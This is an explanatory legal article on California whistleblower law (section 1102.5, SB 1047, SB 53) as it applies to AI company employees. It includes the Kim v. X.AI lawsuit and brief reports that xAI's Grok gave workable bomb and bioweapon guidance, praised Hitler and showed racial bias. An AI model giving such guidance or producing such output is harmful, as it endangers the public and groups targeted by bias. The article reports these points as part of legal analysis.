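# California Labor Code § 1102.5 and whistleblower protections for frontier AI workers

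## What does section 1102.5 protect, and how does a worker prove retaliation?

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower statute. It forbids employers in every industry to punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a public authority or someone inside the organization who can act on the report. The Legislature enacted it in 1984 and has widened it several times since. The statute matters to AI safety because several of the companies that train the most capable AI models have their headquarters in California, and their employees may notice a danger long before any regulator does. But the statute covers only reports of suspected violations, and many of those dangers involve no violation. State legislators tried to close this gap with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

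Employment in California is at will by default. Under section 2922 of the Labor Code, either side can end a job that has no fixed term, and the employer generally needs no good reason. A company can therefore dismiss an employee for complaining unless a contract or another legal rule, such as section 1102.5, prohibits it. Justice Jenkins (2025) noted in *Brown v. City of Inglewood* that section 1102.5 created a right that did not exist at common law, the rules judges have developed case by case.

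### What an employer may not do

Subdivision (a) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from making, adopting or enforcing any rule that prevents employees from disclosing a suspected violation to a government agency or to the right people inside the company. A handbook that told staff never to contact a regulator about illegal conduct would violate subdivision (a) even if nobody lost a job over it.

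Subdivision (b) prohibits retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other punishment) against an employee who has disclosed such information or testified before a public body. It also applies if the employer believes that the employee has made a report or may make one. So a company that fires someone to prevent a call to a regulator cannot defend itself by showing that the call never took place.

Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result" in a violation. Subdivisions (a) and (b) require only reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation, but (c) contains no such phrase. On its face, then, refusing an order is riskier than reporting it, because an employee who has misread the law may be protected for reporting the order but not for refusing it.

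Under subdivision (d), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for having used any of these rights in a former job. Later subdivisions also ban retaliation against a whistleblower's family members and define "employer" to include some companies that get their workers through a labor contractor.

AI companies are likely to invoke the section's exception for trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who breach the confidentiality of those secrets. It makes the same exception for lawyer-client and physician-patient confidences. An employee who attaches a proprietary training method to a report of a violation gives the employer an argument it would not have if the employee had left the method out.

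### Which reports count

Many workplace complaints fall outside section 1102.5. It protects only employees who report information to a recipient listed in the statute and have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law.

The word "employee" originally meant only private employees. The Legislature added public employees in 1992, through section 1106. According to Jenkins, the case of a building inspector in Pomona prompted the change. The inspector told the police that his supervisor had ordered him to violate the building inspection law, and then complained of retaliation. The district attorney declined to prosecute the supervisor because the Labor Code's protections did not cover government workers.

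In *Brown*, the California Supreme Court held unanimously that elected officials are not employees under section 1106 and cannot sue under section 1102.5. Wanda Brown, the elected treasurer of Inglewood, alleged that the mayor had approved an overpayment of about $77,000 to a city contractor. She said the city retaliated by stripping her office of most of its powers and cutting her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404. The court found the text of section 1106 inconclusive and relied on its history. It concluded that the 1992 Legislature had rank-and-file workers in mind, and noted that other whistleblower laws the Legislature considered at the time mentioned officers, while section 1106 did not. The court expressly left other questions about officers and employees open. Section 1106 does not mention independent contractors either, so a worker whom a company classifies as one may first have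 to prove that the classification is wrong.

Section 1102.5 covers reports that someone has violated a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation, even if the law has nothing to do with employment. It does not cover reports of a breach of the company's own principles or of a danger that no law forbids.

Section 1102.5 covers reports made to government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies conducting an inquiry, anyone with authority over the employee, and any other employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. The list does not include journalists or colleagues without such authority. Employees who do not know which agency to approach can call the whistleblower hotline that section 1102.7 requires the state Attorney General to run. The Attorney General's office refers calls to the appropriate authority and keeps the caller's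 identity confidential during the initial review. The protection applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, which is important for compliance and safety staff, whose work consists largely of telling managers about problems.

Section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation, the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), in an opinion by Justice Liu. A bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to immigration authorities and told her never to come back. The Court of Appeal held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew he had failed to pay her. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the statute protects reports to people who can "correct" a violation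 as well as to people who can "discover" it, and that excluding reports of known violations would deny protection to a coworker who corroborates an earlier complaint.

The nightclub never appeared in the case, so the court appointed a lawyer to defend the narrower reading. He warned that the broader one would "convert everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases." Liu answered that the reasonable cause requirement already prevents this. It is an objective test of whether a reasonable person with the same facts would suspect a violation. Disagreements over policy choices or discretionary decisions do not meet it.

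Section 1102.5 can protect an employee who is wrong about the law. *Wage Complaints in California*, by the law firm Lewitt Hackman, describes the case of Manuel Contreras, who told supervisors at Green Thumb Produce that the company was breaking California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than coworkers who did similar work. The company fired him the next day. The Act forbids only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not think any of these explained the gap. A jury found for him. The trial judge threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict, but the Court of Appeal restored it in December 2025.

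Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) reproduces the key passages of the decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*. A deputy labor commissioner had told Contreras that the company might have violated the law, and the state's list of frequently asked questions often left out the words "sex, race, or ethnicity." The court held that a lay person could reasonably misread the law, and that reasonableness is generally a question for the jury. But Contreras could name a real statute, and the court distinguished his case from one in which the employee points to no identifiable law. An in-house lawyer who made the same mistake would probably fare worse, since the court relied heavily on Contreras's lack of legal training.

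### How the statute grew

The 1984 version was much narrower than the current one. Liu and Jenkins trace most of the changes up to 2013 in their opinions.

| Year of enactment | Change |
|---|---|
| 1984 | The Legislature creates section 1102.5, which protects only reports to a government or law enforcement agency. |
| 1992 | Section 1106 brings in state and local government employees. |
| 2003 | After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, amendments protect refusals to break the law and whistleblowing in a former job. They also add a penalty of up to $10,000 for corporations and limited liability companies, the burden of proof in section 1102.6 and the Attorney General's hotline. |
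| 2013 | Protection extends to reports inside the company and to violations of local rules. |
| 2020 | Courts gain the power to award attorney's fees to successful plaintiffs. |
| 2023 | SB 497 directs the penalty to the employee, applies it to every kind of employer and adds a 90-day presumption to section 98.6. |

The 2013 change matters most for a typical employee, who will usually tell a manager about a problem before telling the government. Until then, a private employee who told only a manager had no claim under section 1102.5. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, reports that critics of the 2020 change argued that fee awards would push employees toward litigation and away from settlement, but did not convince the Legislature. The 2023 amendment took effect on 1 January 2024 and is still the latest listed in the California Labor Code's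 *§ 1102.5* (2026).

The 90-day presumption comes from section 98.6, a neighboring ban on retaliation that covers a range of Labor Code rights and incorporates the conduct that section 1102.5 protects. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the protected activity, section 98.6 now creates a presumption in favor of the employee's claim, which the employer has to rebut. But as Liu pointed out in *Kolla's*, only section 1102.5 authorizes attorney's fees, and it has its own standard of proof. A worker fired soon after a report therefore has good reason to sue under both.

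### The two-step burden of proof

Few employers admit to firing someone for whistleblowing. The employer usually has some other complaint about the worker on file, such as a missed target or a poor review, and the complaint is often accurate. The outcome of these cases depends on what each side has to prove.

Under section 1102.6, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the protected activity. Lawyers call this the same-decision defense. SB 53 copies these two steps for certain workers at AI developers.

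For years after 2003, however, some courts overlooked section 1102.6 and kept using the test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court case on job discrimination. Under that test, the burden of proof stays with the employee throughout. The employee makes an initial showing of retaliation, the employer produces evidence of a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext.

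The California Supreme Court settled the matter in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Kruger. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. Lawson said his supervisor ordered him to mistint slow-selling paint so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson refused and complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson, who had missed sales targets and the goals of a performance improvement plan.

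A federal trial court applied *McDonnell Douglas*, found too little evidence that PPG's stated reason was a pretext, and ruled for the company without a trial. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court which test governs. Kruger, writing for a unanimous court, answered that section 1102.6 does. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, courts look for the one true reason behind a dismissal, whereas section 1102.6 allows for several reasons, and an employee can meet the initial burden even if the employer's other reasons were genuine. The employee must still prove retaliatory intent. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

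Suppose that an engineer at a data center company emails her manager that the backup generators have run for more hours than the local air district's rules allow. She has also missed two project deadlines. Nine weeks later the company fires her and cites the deadlines. After she sues, her attorney finds a message in which the manager tells human resources that she is "always late, and now she's writing things down for the regulators."

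At step one, the message is good evidence that the report played some part in the decision. She does not have to show that the deadlines were an excuse, or even that they mattered less than the report. At step two, the company must prove that it would have fired her over the deadlines alone. It will probably fail if three other engineers missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs, but it may well succeed if it can produce a dismissal letter that it drafted the week before her email.

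Under *McDonnell Douglas* the same engineer would have had to prove that the deadlines were a pretext. Since she really did miss them, she might never have reached a jury. (The nine weeks would also bring her within the 90-day presumption if she sued under section 98.6 too.)

PPG objected that such a low bar would send meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that employers can also raise the same-decision defense before trial, and that a company unhappy with the standard should ask the Legislature to change it. This reading of the statute seems right, and later decisions have shown that the defense can succeed.

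The case of D'Andre Lampkin, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, shows that an employee can prove whistleblowing played a part in an employer's actions and still win no damages. Lampkin stopped a man on suspicion of soliciting a prostitute. By Lampkin's account, the man, a retired deputy, showed his badge and warned that he still had connections in the department. Lampkin reported the encounter and alleged that the man's friends then instigated reprisals, including a suspension and a search of Lampkin's home. He sued in 2017. In 2023 a jury found that his protected activity had been a factor in the department's actions, but that the department would have taken the same actions anyway, and it awarded no damages. The trial judge still granted him $400,000 in attorney's fees and about $52,000 in costs.

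In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), the California Court of Appeal reversed both awards. The statute allows fees for a "successful action," and the court held that an action is not successful when the employer proves the same-decision defense and the employee obtains no relief. Lampkin, the employee, relied on a 2013 case under the state's employment discrimination law, where an employer that proves the defense may still have to pay the employee's fees. The court found that law too different in wording and structure for the case to apply. It drew on *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), which held that the defense under section 1102.6 bars all relief, including a declaration that the employer broke the law.

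An employee can therefore prove that retaliation played a part and still lose, with years of legal bills to pay. The employee can't easily judge this risk in advance, because the evidence of what the employer would otherwise have done is mostly in the employer's files.

### Remedies

An employee who wins a private lawsuit can recover damages, and the court may add reasonable attorney's fees. An employee can also file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces California's wage and workplace laws. In *Kolla's*, the commissioner's office investigated a bartender's complaint and proposed that the nightclub reinstate her, pay her lost wages and pay civil penalties. When the club declined, the commissioner sued it, so the bartender did not have to.

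In addition to other remedies, the California Labor Code provides for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The Labor Commissioner sets the amount based on the nature and seriousness of the violation, including the economic or mental harm to the employee and the chilling effect on others in the workplace. Since the start of 2024, the penalty has gone to the employee who was retaliated against instead of the state. For a well-paid engineer at an AI company, $10,000 is small compared with lost salary and stock, so damages will usually matter far more.

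## Does section 1102.5 protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law?

Section 1102.5 usually does not protect such a warning, because the worker must reasonably believe that someone is violating a law, however serious the danger is. Suppose an AI researcher tells her manager that a new model could help a novice grow anthrax. Unless she reasonably believes that someone is breaking a law in connection with that danger, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing her for the warning.

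Under the standard jury instruction, as reproduced in Justia's *Whistleblower Protection*, employees likewise get no protection for disclosing policies they consider "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like."

### How courts have applied the requirement

James Carter, a teacher and basketball coach, had a jury verdict of nearly $1.2 million overturned because his concern was not based on any law. He had learned that the football coach at his school had advised a student to gain weight with protein drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement. When the student went to hospital with kidney problems, Carter told the athletic director. He later moved to a school in another district, where the football coach's wife became interim principal, and that district ended his employment after two years. The jury found that his report was a motivating reason for the district's decision.

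In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. Irion wrote for the court that the district's decision may have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty," but that no law barred coaches from recommending such drinks, and only the Legislature could ban the practice.

Parts of the reasoning in *Carter* are out of date. Irion relied on an earlier case, *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), which denied whistleblower status to "exclusively internal personnel disclosures." The Legislature has since extended section 1102.5 to reports inside the company. Irion also counted against Carter the fact that the coach had not broken any law, but the worker in *Contreras* won without showing an actual violation. Irion gave two other reasons that still hold. Carter was not acting on a suspected violation when he went to the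 athletic director, and such a suspicion would have been unreasonable because creatine is legal.

The California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012) limits an argument employers sometimes make, that a safety complaint is just a disagreement about policy. Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a college administrator, had reported concerns about hiring, grant money and student registrations, and a jury rejected her claims. The trial judge had told the jurors that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters are not protected disclosures." According to Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist.* (2012), a law firm's note on the decision, the appeal court held that this was an error. A reasonable belief that a policy is illegal is enough, even if the employee also disagrees with the policy.

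The same court approved an instruction that "efforts to determine if a practice violates the law" are not protected. An engineer who asks the legal department whether a product launch is lawful may therefore have less protection than one who states that it isn't. The court also approved an instruction that reporting publicly known facts is not a protected disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with the California Supreme Court's later decision in *Kolla's* that section 1102.5 protects reports of violations the recipient already knows about.

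An employee does not have to cite a law when making the report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a deputy district attorney had told his supervisors several times that the office could not prove a murder case and should drop it. He believed that continuing would violate the defendant's right to due process, but he never explicitly said that the county was breaking the law. The Court of Appeal let his claim go ahead because the statute requires employees to disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a violation, without requiring them to cite the law. The employee will still need to identify a law once the case reaches court, and must have suspected a violation when making the report. An email saying "I think this is illegal" is useful evidence of that suspicion.

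Subdivision (c), as its wording suggests, sets a stricter standard for employees who refuse an order. *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) concerned a county environmental health official who said he had suffered retaliation for refusing to take part in illegal practices. A jury found for him, but the Court of Appeal reversed. The court held that the employee must identify the activity and show that it actually would have violated a particular statute, rule or regulation. An AI engineer who refuses to remove a safety filter must therefore be right that removing it would break the law, and in most cases no law will require the filter.

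### Violations that have not happened yet

Much AI safety work is forecasting. A researcher tests a model before release and predicts what users will do with it. If the researcher warns that someone will eventually use the model to commit a crime, it is unclear whether section 1102.5 protects the warning.

Employers can argue from the wording that subdivision (b) does not protect warnings about future violations. It protects information that "discloses" a violation, in the present tense, while subdivision (c) covers refusals to participate in activity that "would result" in one. A court could infer that the Legislature knew how to cover future violations and did so only for refusals. But the statute also protects reports to people with authority to correct a violation, and it would be strange to encourage employees to stay silent until the harm is done. *Ross* helps employees a little because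 the prosecutor was trying to stop a violation from continuing, though that prosecution was already under way. The California Supreme Court has not decided the question.

In practice, an employee is in a much better position if the company has already done something illegal. An employee who says "We told customers that the model passed a chemical weapons test, and we never ran the test" is describing a probable violation that has already occurred. "Next month's model will help people make nerve gas" is a forecast, though it may be more important for managers to hear.

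### Other legal routes

Workplace safety law is more generous about what counts as a danger. Section 6310 of the Labor Code prohibits retaliation against employees who complain in good faith about unsafe working conditions, and in *Hentzel v. Singer Co.* (1982) the Court of Appeal held that the complaint does not have to involve a breach of any existing safety standard. But the complaint must be about working conditions. *California Jury Instruction CACI 4605 Whistleblower Protection* (2023), from California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer, gives the example of a complaint to the state's occupational safety division about unsafe working conditions. A technician's report of overheating batteries in a server room fits that description, but a researcher's worry about what strangers will do with a chatbot generally does not.

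Consumer protection law seems more promising for AI workers. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and courts have found some conduct "unfair" even though no other law forbids it. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits companies from claiming that a product has qualities it lacks. If a developer advertises a model as safe and its own tests show otherwise, an employee who reports the mismatch is reporting a suspected violation, and section 1102.5 applies as usual. But this route depends on what the company has told the public, so an employee has little to report if the developer makes no safety claims or openly admits the danger.

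An employee can also sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed separately from the statute. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), the standard jury instruction, gives the example of a company firing a worker for refusing to fix prices. The importance of preventing mass casualties would not by itself support such a claim, because courts require the policy to come from a constitutional or statutory provision. The policy must also benefit the public, have been well established at the time of the dismissal, and be fundamental. Carter brought this kind of claim, relying on a statute about helping pupils take prescribed medication, but Irion found that the statute merely permitted certain conduct and prohibited nothing.

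The California Supreme Court widened the claim somewhat in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998). Richard Green inspected parts at an aircraft component manufacturer and complained to managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations because they carried out a policy that Congress had set by statute. Until 2026, an AI engineer with a similar complaint about a model that failed a safety test would have struggled to find any equivalent to the detailed rules on aircraft parts that Green could cite.

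So the public policy claim does little to protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. It is useful mainly as an addition to a section 1102.5 claim, since it allows punitive damages. It also requires the employee to show that the protected conduct was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal, which is harder to show than a contributing factor.

### Laws that do protect reports of danger

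Other legislatures have protected warnings about dangers that break no law. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected private-sector workers who report what they reasonably believe is either a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." Before the amendment, the worker had to show an actual violation that also created such a danger. The current version also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger to the public.

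Most disputes in an AI case would probably be about the word "specific." A report that a named model gave testers working instructions for culturing a pathogen looks specific enough. A general warning that AI may escape human control within a decade probably does not, even if many experts share the concern.

California's own example is section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, which protects patients, nurses, doctors and other workers at a health facility who complain about unsafe care or conditions. They do not have to show that anyone broke a law, and if the facility retaliates within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes the complaint was the reason. This section protects a nurse who complains that the hospital's diagnostic software misses strokes, but an engineer at the company that built the software who makes the same complaint to her manager has to find a law the company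 is breaking before section 1102.5 protects her.

Several statutes give similar protection to government workers. The District of Columbia protects its own employees when they report "threats to public health or safety" to any person, according to the D.C. Courts' *Ishakwue v. DC* (2022). New Mexico's law on public employers covers a "substantial and specific danger to the public," according to a jury instruction on NMOneSource. These examples weaken the objection that danger is too vague a standard for a court to apply. A stronger objection is that private employers would face lawsuits over judgment calls they are entitled to make, a concern California judges took seriously in *Patten*.

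### Contractors and the press

Section 1102.5 protects only employees, but AI developers also use many outside workers, including people who rate model outputs and specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. Those whom a company calls contractors can argue that they are employees, because the Labor Code now presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. But the presumption has many exceptions, and a university researcher who tests a model through a consulting business may well fall under one.

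Section 1102.5 also does not protect an employee who goes only to a journalist, even with proof of a crime. An employee who reports to an agency first and then talks to the press is still protected for the report, but the company can argue that it would have fired the employee for the interview alone. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who disclose information about their working conditions and does not limit whom they may tell. It would protect an employee who told a reporter about hours or injuries, but not one who described what a model can do.

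### Kim v. X.AI Corp.

A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raises most of these problems. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the company's chatbot Grok, alleges that xAI fired him for warning about bioweapons and racial bias. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the *Complaint* (2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026 as case 26CV495445. It presents only Kim's side and names as defendants xAI and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026.

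Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and was promoted that December, after which he reported to co-founder Jimmy Ba. He alleges that he complained that month to Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company was giving AI safety too few resources. In January 2025 he told Hendrycks that Grok could give users workable guidance on making bombs or bioweapons, and he says he raised the same issues with Ba. In July discussions with Keiran Paster, who led a research team, he proposed strengthening tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Ba allegedly responded to such warnings by saying that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway."

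The complaints about bias began in June 2025, when Kim and Hendrycks started to study how Grok treated different racial groups. Kim alleges that he warned Ba the model was biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler." Kim moved to the safety team full time that month, and in August he sent a written report on discrimination to xAI's legal department. Ba received a copy. Kim also presented his findings to Lily Lim, then head of legal, and later to Musk, whom he updated again on Friday 12 September.

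Ba fired Kim the following Monday, 15 September 2025, the week Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work. According to Kim, Ba said the safety project was "not working out." Kim dialed Hendrycks into the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Hendrycks allegedly told Kim later that night that Ba kept changing his explanation. If Hendrycks testifies to this, it will be valuable evidence of retaliation, though xAI may point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Kim now leads.

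Kim makes five claims:

- retaliation under section 1102.5(b)
- retaliation under section 98.6
- wrongful discharge in violation of public policy
- unfair competition
- breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, because xAI allegedly fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting

The August report and the September briefing were both within 90 days of the dismissal, so the presumption in section 98.6 could help him if those reports count as protected. He does not sue under section 1102.5(c), which is sensible after *Nejadian*. SB 53 cannot help him because it took effect more than three months after he lost his job.

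The difficulty is finding the violation. Kim's lawyers name four laws in particular.

| Law | What it covers | Difficulty for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B) | Giving someone information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime | A general risk of misuse does not show that xAI knew what any particular user intended. |
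| Government Code § 11549.63 | A declaration that AI should not discriminate and needs "proactive guardrails" | It comes from a 2024 act mainly about state agencies' use of AI, and the passage Kim quotes imposes no duty on companies. |
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | The "unlawful" part needs another broken law, and the meaning of "unfair" is open to dispute. |
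| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Claiming that a product has qualities it lacks | Kim says he believed xAI was misleading consumers, but describes no occasion on which he reported misleading claims. |

Kim does not have to prove that xAI broke any of these laws, and as an engineer without legal training he can rely on *Contreras*. The explosives statute exists, and a lay person might think it covers a chatbot that explains bombmaking to anyone who asks. His lawyers say the standard is whether xAI "knew or had reason to know" of a user's violent intent, which is looser than the statute's wording. The Government Code provision is weaker support because, like the school medication statute in *Carter*, it prohibits nothing.

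The weapons warnings also have a timing problem. Kim says he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts," but xAI can argue that predicting a violation does not disclose one. His bias reports are stronger on this point because they described how Grok was already behaving. But his lawyers cite no conventional civil rights statute for them. They might have cited the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars California businesses from discriminating against customers, although it is uncertain how that act applies to a chatbot's answers.

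The choice of recipients matters less than it might seem to, because Ba was Kim's supervisor and a report to him counts even if he was the person at fault. Musk and Lim are also strong recipients, but the complaint ties them mainly to the bias findings. Hendrycks may have been an outside adviser and not an employee with power to investigate or correct anything. The same doubt about authority applies to Paster and to Alex Pan, a member of the safety team who heard about the bias findings. If Ba denies that Kim warned him about weapons, the claim that Kim gave those warnings would depend largely on conversations with Hendrycks and Paster.

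Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of the coding model Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. This is the complaint's most concrete account of lawbreaking, but section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of EU law, and Kim does not say that he reported the conduct. The allegation may still be useful as evidence of Ba's attitude to safety rules.

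On these allegations, the bias reports look like the stronger basis for the lawsuit, although bioweapons are a much more serious danger. A New York worker with the same facts could argue directly that instructions for making anthrax are a substantial and specific danger to the public.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the lawsuit, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The dispute came up again on 16 October 2026 at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. SpaceX attended after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports. Kim testified too, and Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, writes that he described pressure from the company to bypass safety features. Gabriela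 Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager at SpaceX, told the council that she did not know about the firing. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. News reports up to that point had mentioned no ruling in Kim's case.

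## How did the proposed protections change from SB 1047 to SB 53?

SB 1047 would have protected a broad group of people who warned the state about a dangerous AI model, even if nobody had broken a law. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it at first covered a similar group. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed the group to employees in certain safety roles. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

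### What AI workers asked for

Ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough for AI workers because "they focus on illegal activity," argued Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June. All thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

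- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no use of vested pay or stock to punish such criticism
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture in which staff may discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

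The first commitment was a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. William Saunders, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that the company gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement. He said that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and anyone who signed could not tell others about the agreement (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, transcript).

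Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that they had millions of dollars at stake. OpenAI said it had reversed the policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. In Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, senators asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce such agreements. OpenAI whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

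At the hearing, Saunders asked for protections covering suspected risks to society as well as suspected violations of law. He also wanted the government to name someone employees could contact, a request he repeated in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the senators that potential whistleblowers had to guess whether a problem was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to cover.

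SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision at the time. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had written to him in support of it, according to Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*.

### SB 1047's whistleblower section

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models." At first, these were mainly models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. The whistleblower rules in Section 22607 prohibited developers and their contractors and subcontractors from preventing employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did.

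The definition of "employee" included corporate officers. It also included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. An outside specialist hired by a developer to test a model for bioweapons knowledge would probably have qualified.

The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was not complying with the bill's safety requirements, or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm or materially helping someone else cause it. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law," which directly addressed the problem that the Right to Warn signatories had raised. It also included models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

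Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer could have answered some warnings by showing that the information was already available.

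SB 1047 required developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, which contractors' employees could also use. To use it, an employee needed only to believe in good faith that the developer had broken the bill's safety rules or another law, misled people about its safety protocol, or failed to tell employees about known risks. The developer had to give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it also had to share the reports with officers and directors who were not implicated in them.

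But section 22607 banned retaliation only for reports to the two state officials. An employee who went to her manager would have had to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. SB 1047 would have made such violations much easier to identify, because it prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a company had released a model that could guide a novice through making nerve gas, an employee who objected could have cited that prohibition. SB 53 mainly regulates what developers must disclose and has no equivalent ban. For employees who raise a danger inside the company, the missing ban may matter as much as the law's exclusion of some workers, which critics have focused on.

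SB 1047 was more limited in its remedies. It let an employee ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, for example to stop a dismissal, but left lawsuits for damages and penalties to the Attorney General. The penalty for retaliation was the one in section 1102.5, at most $10,000.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The whistleblower section does not appear to have been the reason for the veto. *SB 53* (2025), a 16 July analysis of the later bill by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Newsom's veto message at length. He argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model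 was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. None of these objections concerns protection for people who report danger.

The wider opposition also focused on other parts of the bill. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that businesses feared the bill would stifle innovation and drive developers out of California, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of the state's congressional delegation opposed it.

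### SB 53 from January to July 2025

Wiener's second attempt began as a much smaller bill. By 27 March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) had two parts: a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and whistleblower protections. Wiener had kept a part of SB 1047 that Newsom had not criticized and left out all of the old bill's safety requirements.

The March version of SB 53 copied its definition of "employee" from SB 1047, which covered contractors working on risk, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. The definition still mentioned "covered models," a term the new bill did not define. It also described a contractor as a firm and its managers, so it was unclear whether a freelancer counted.

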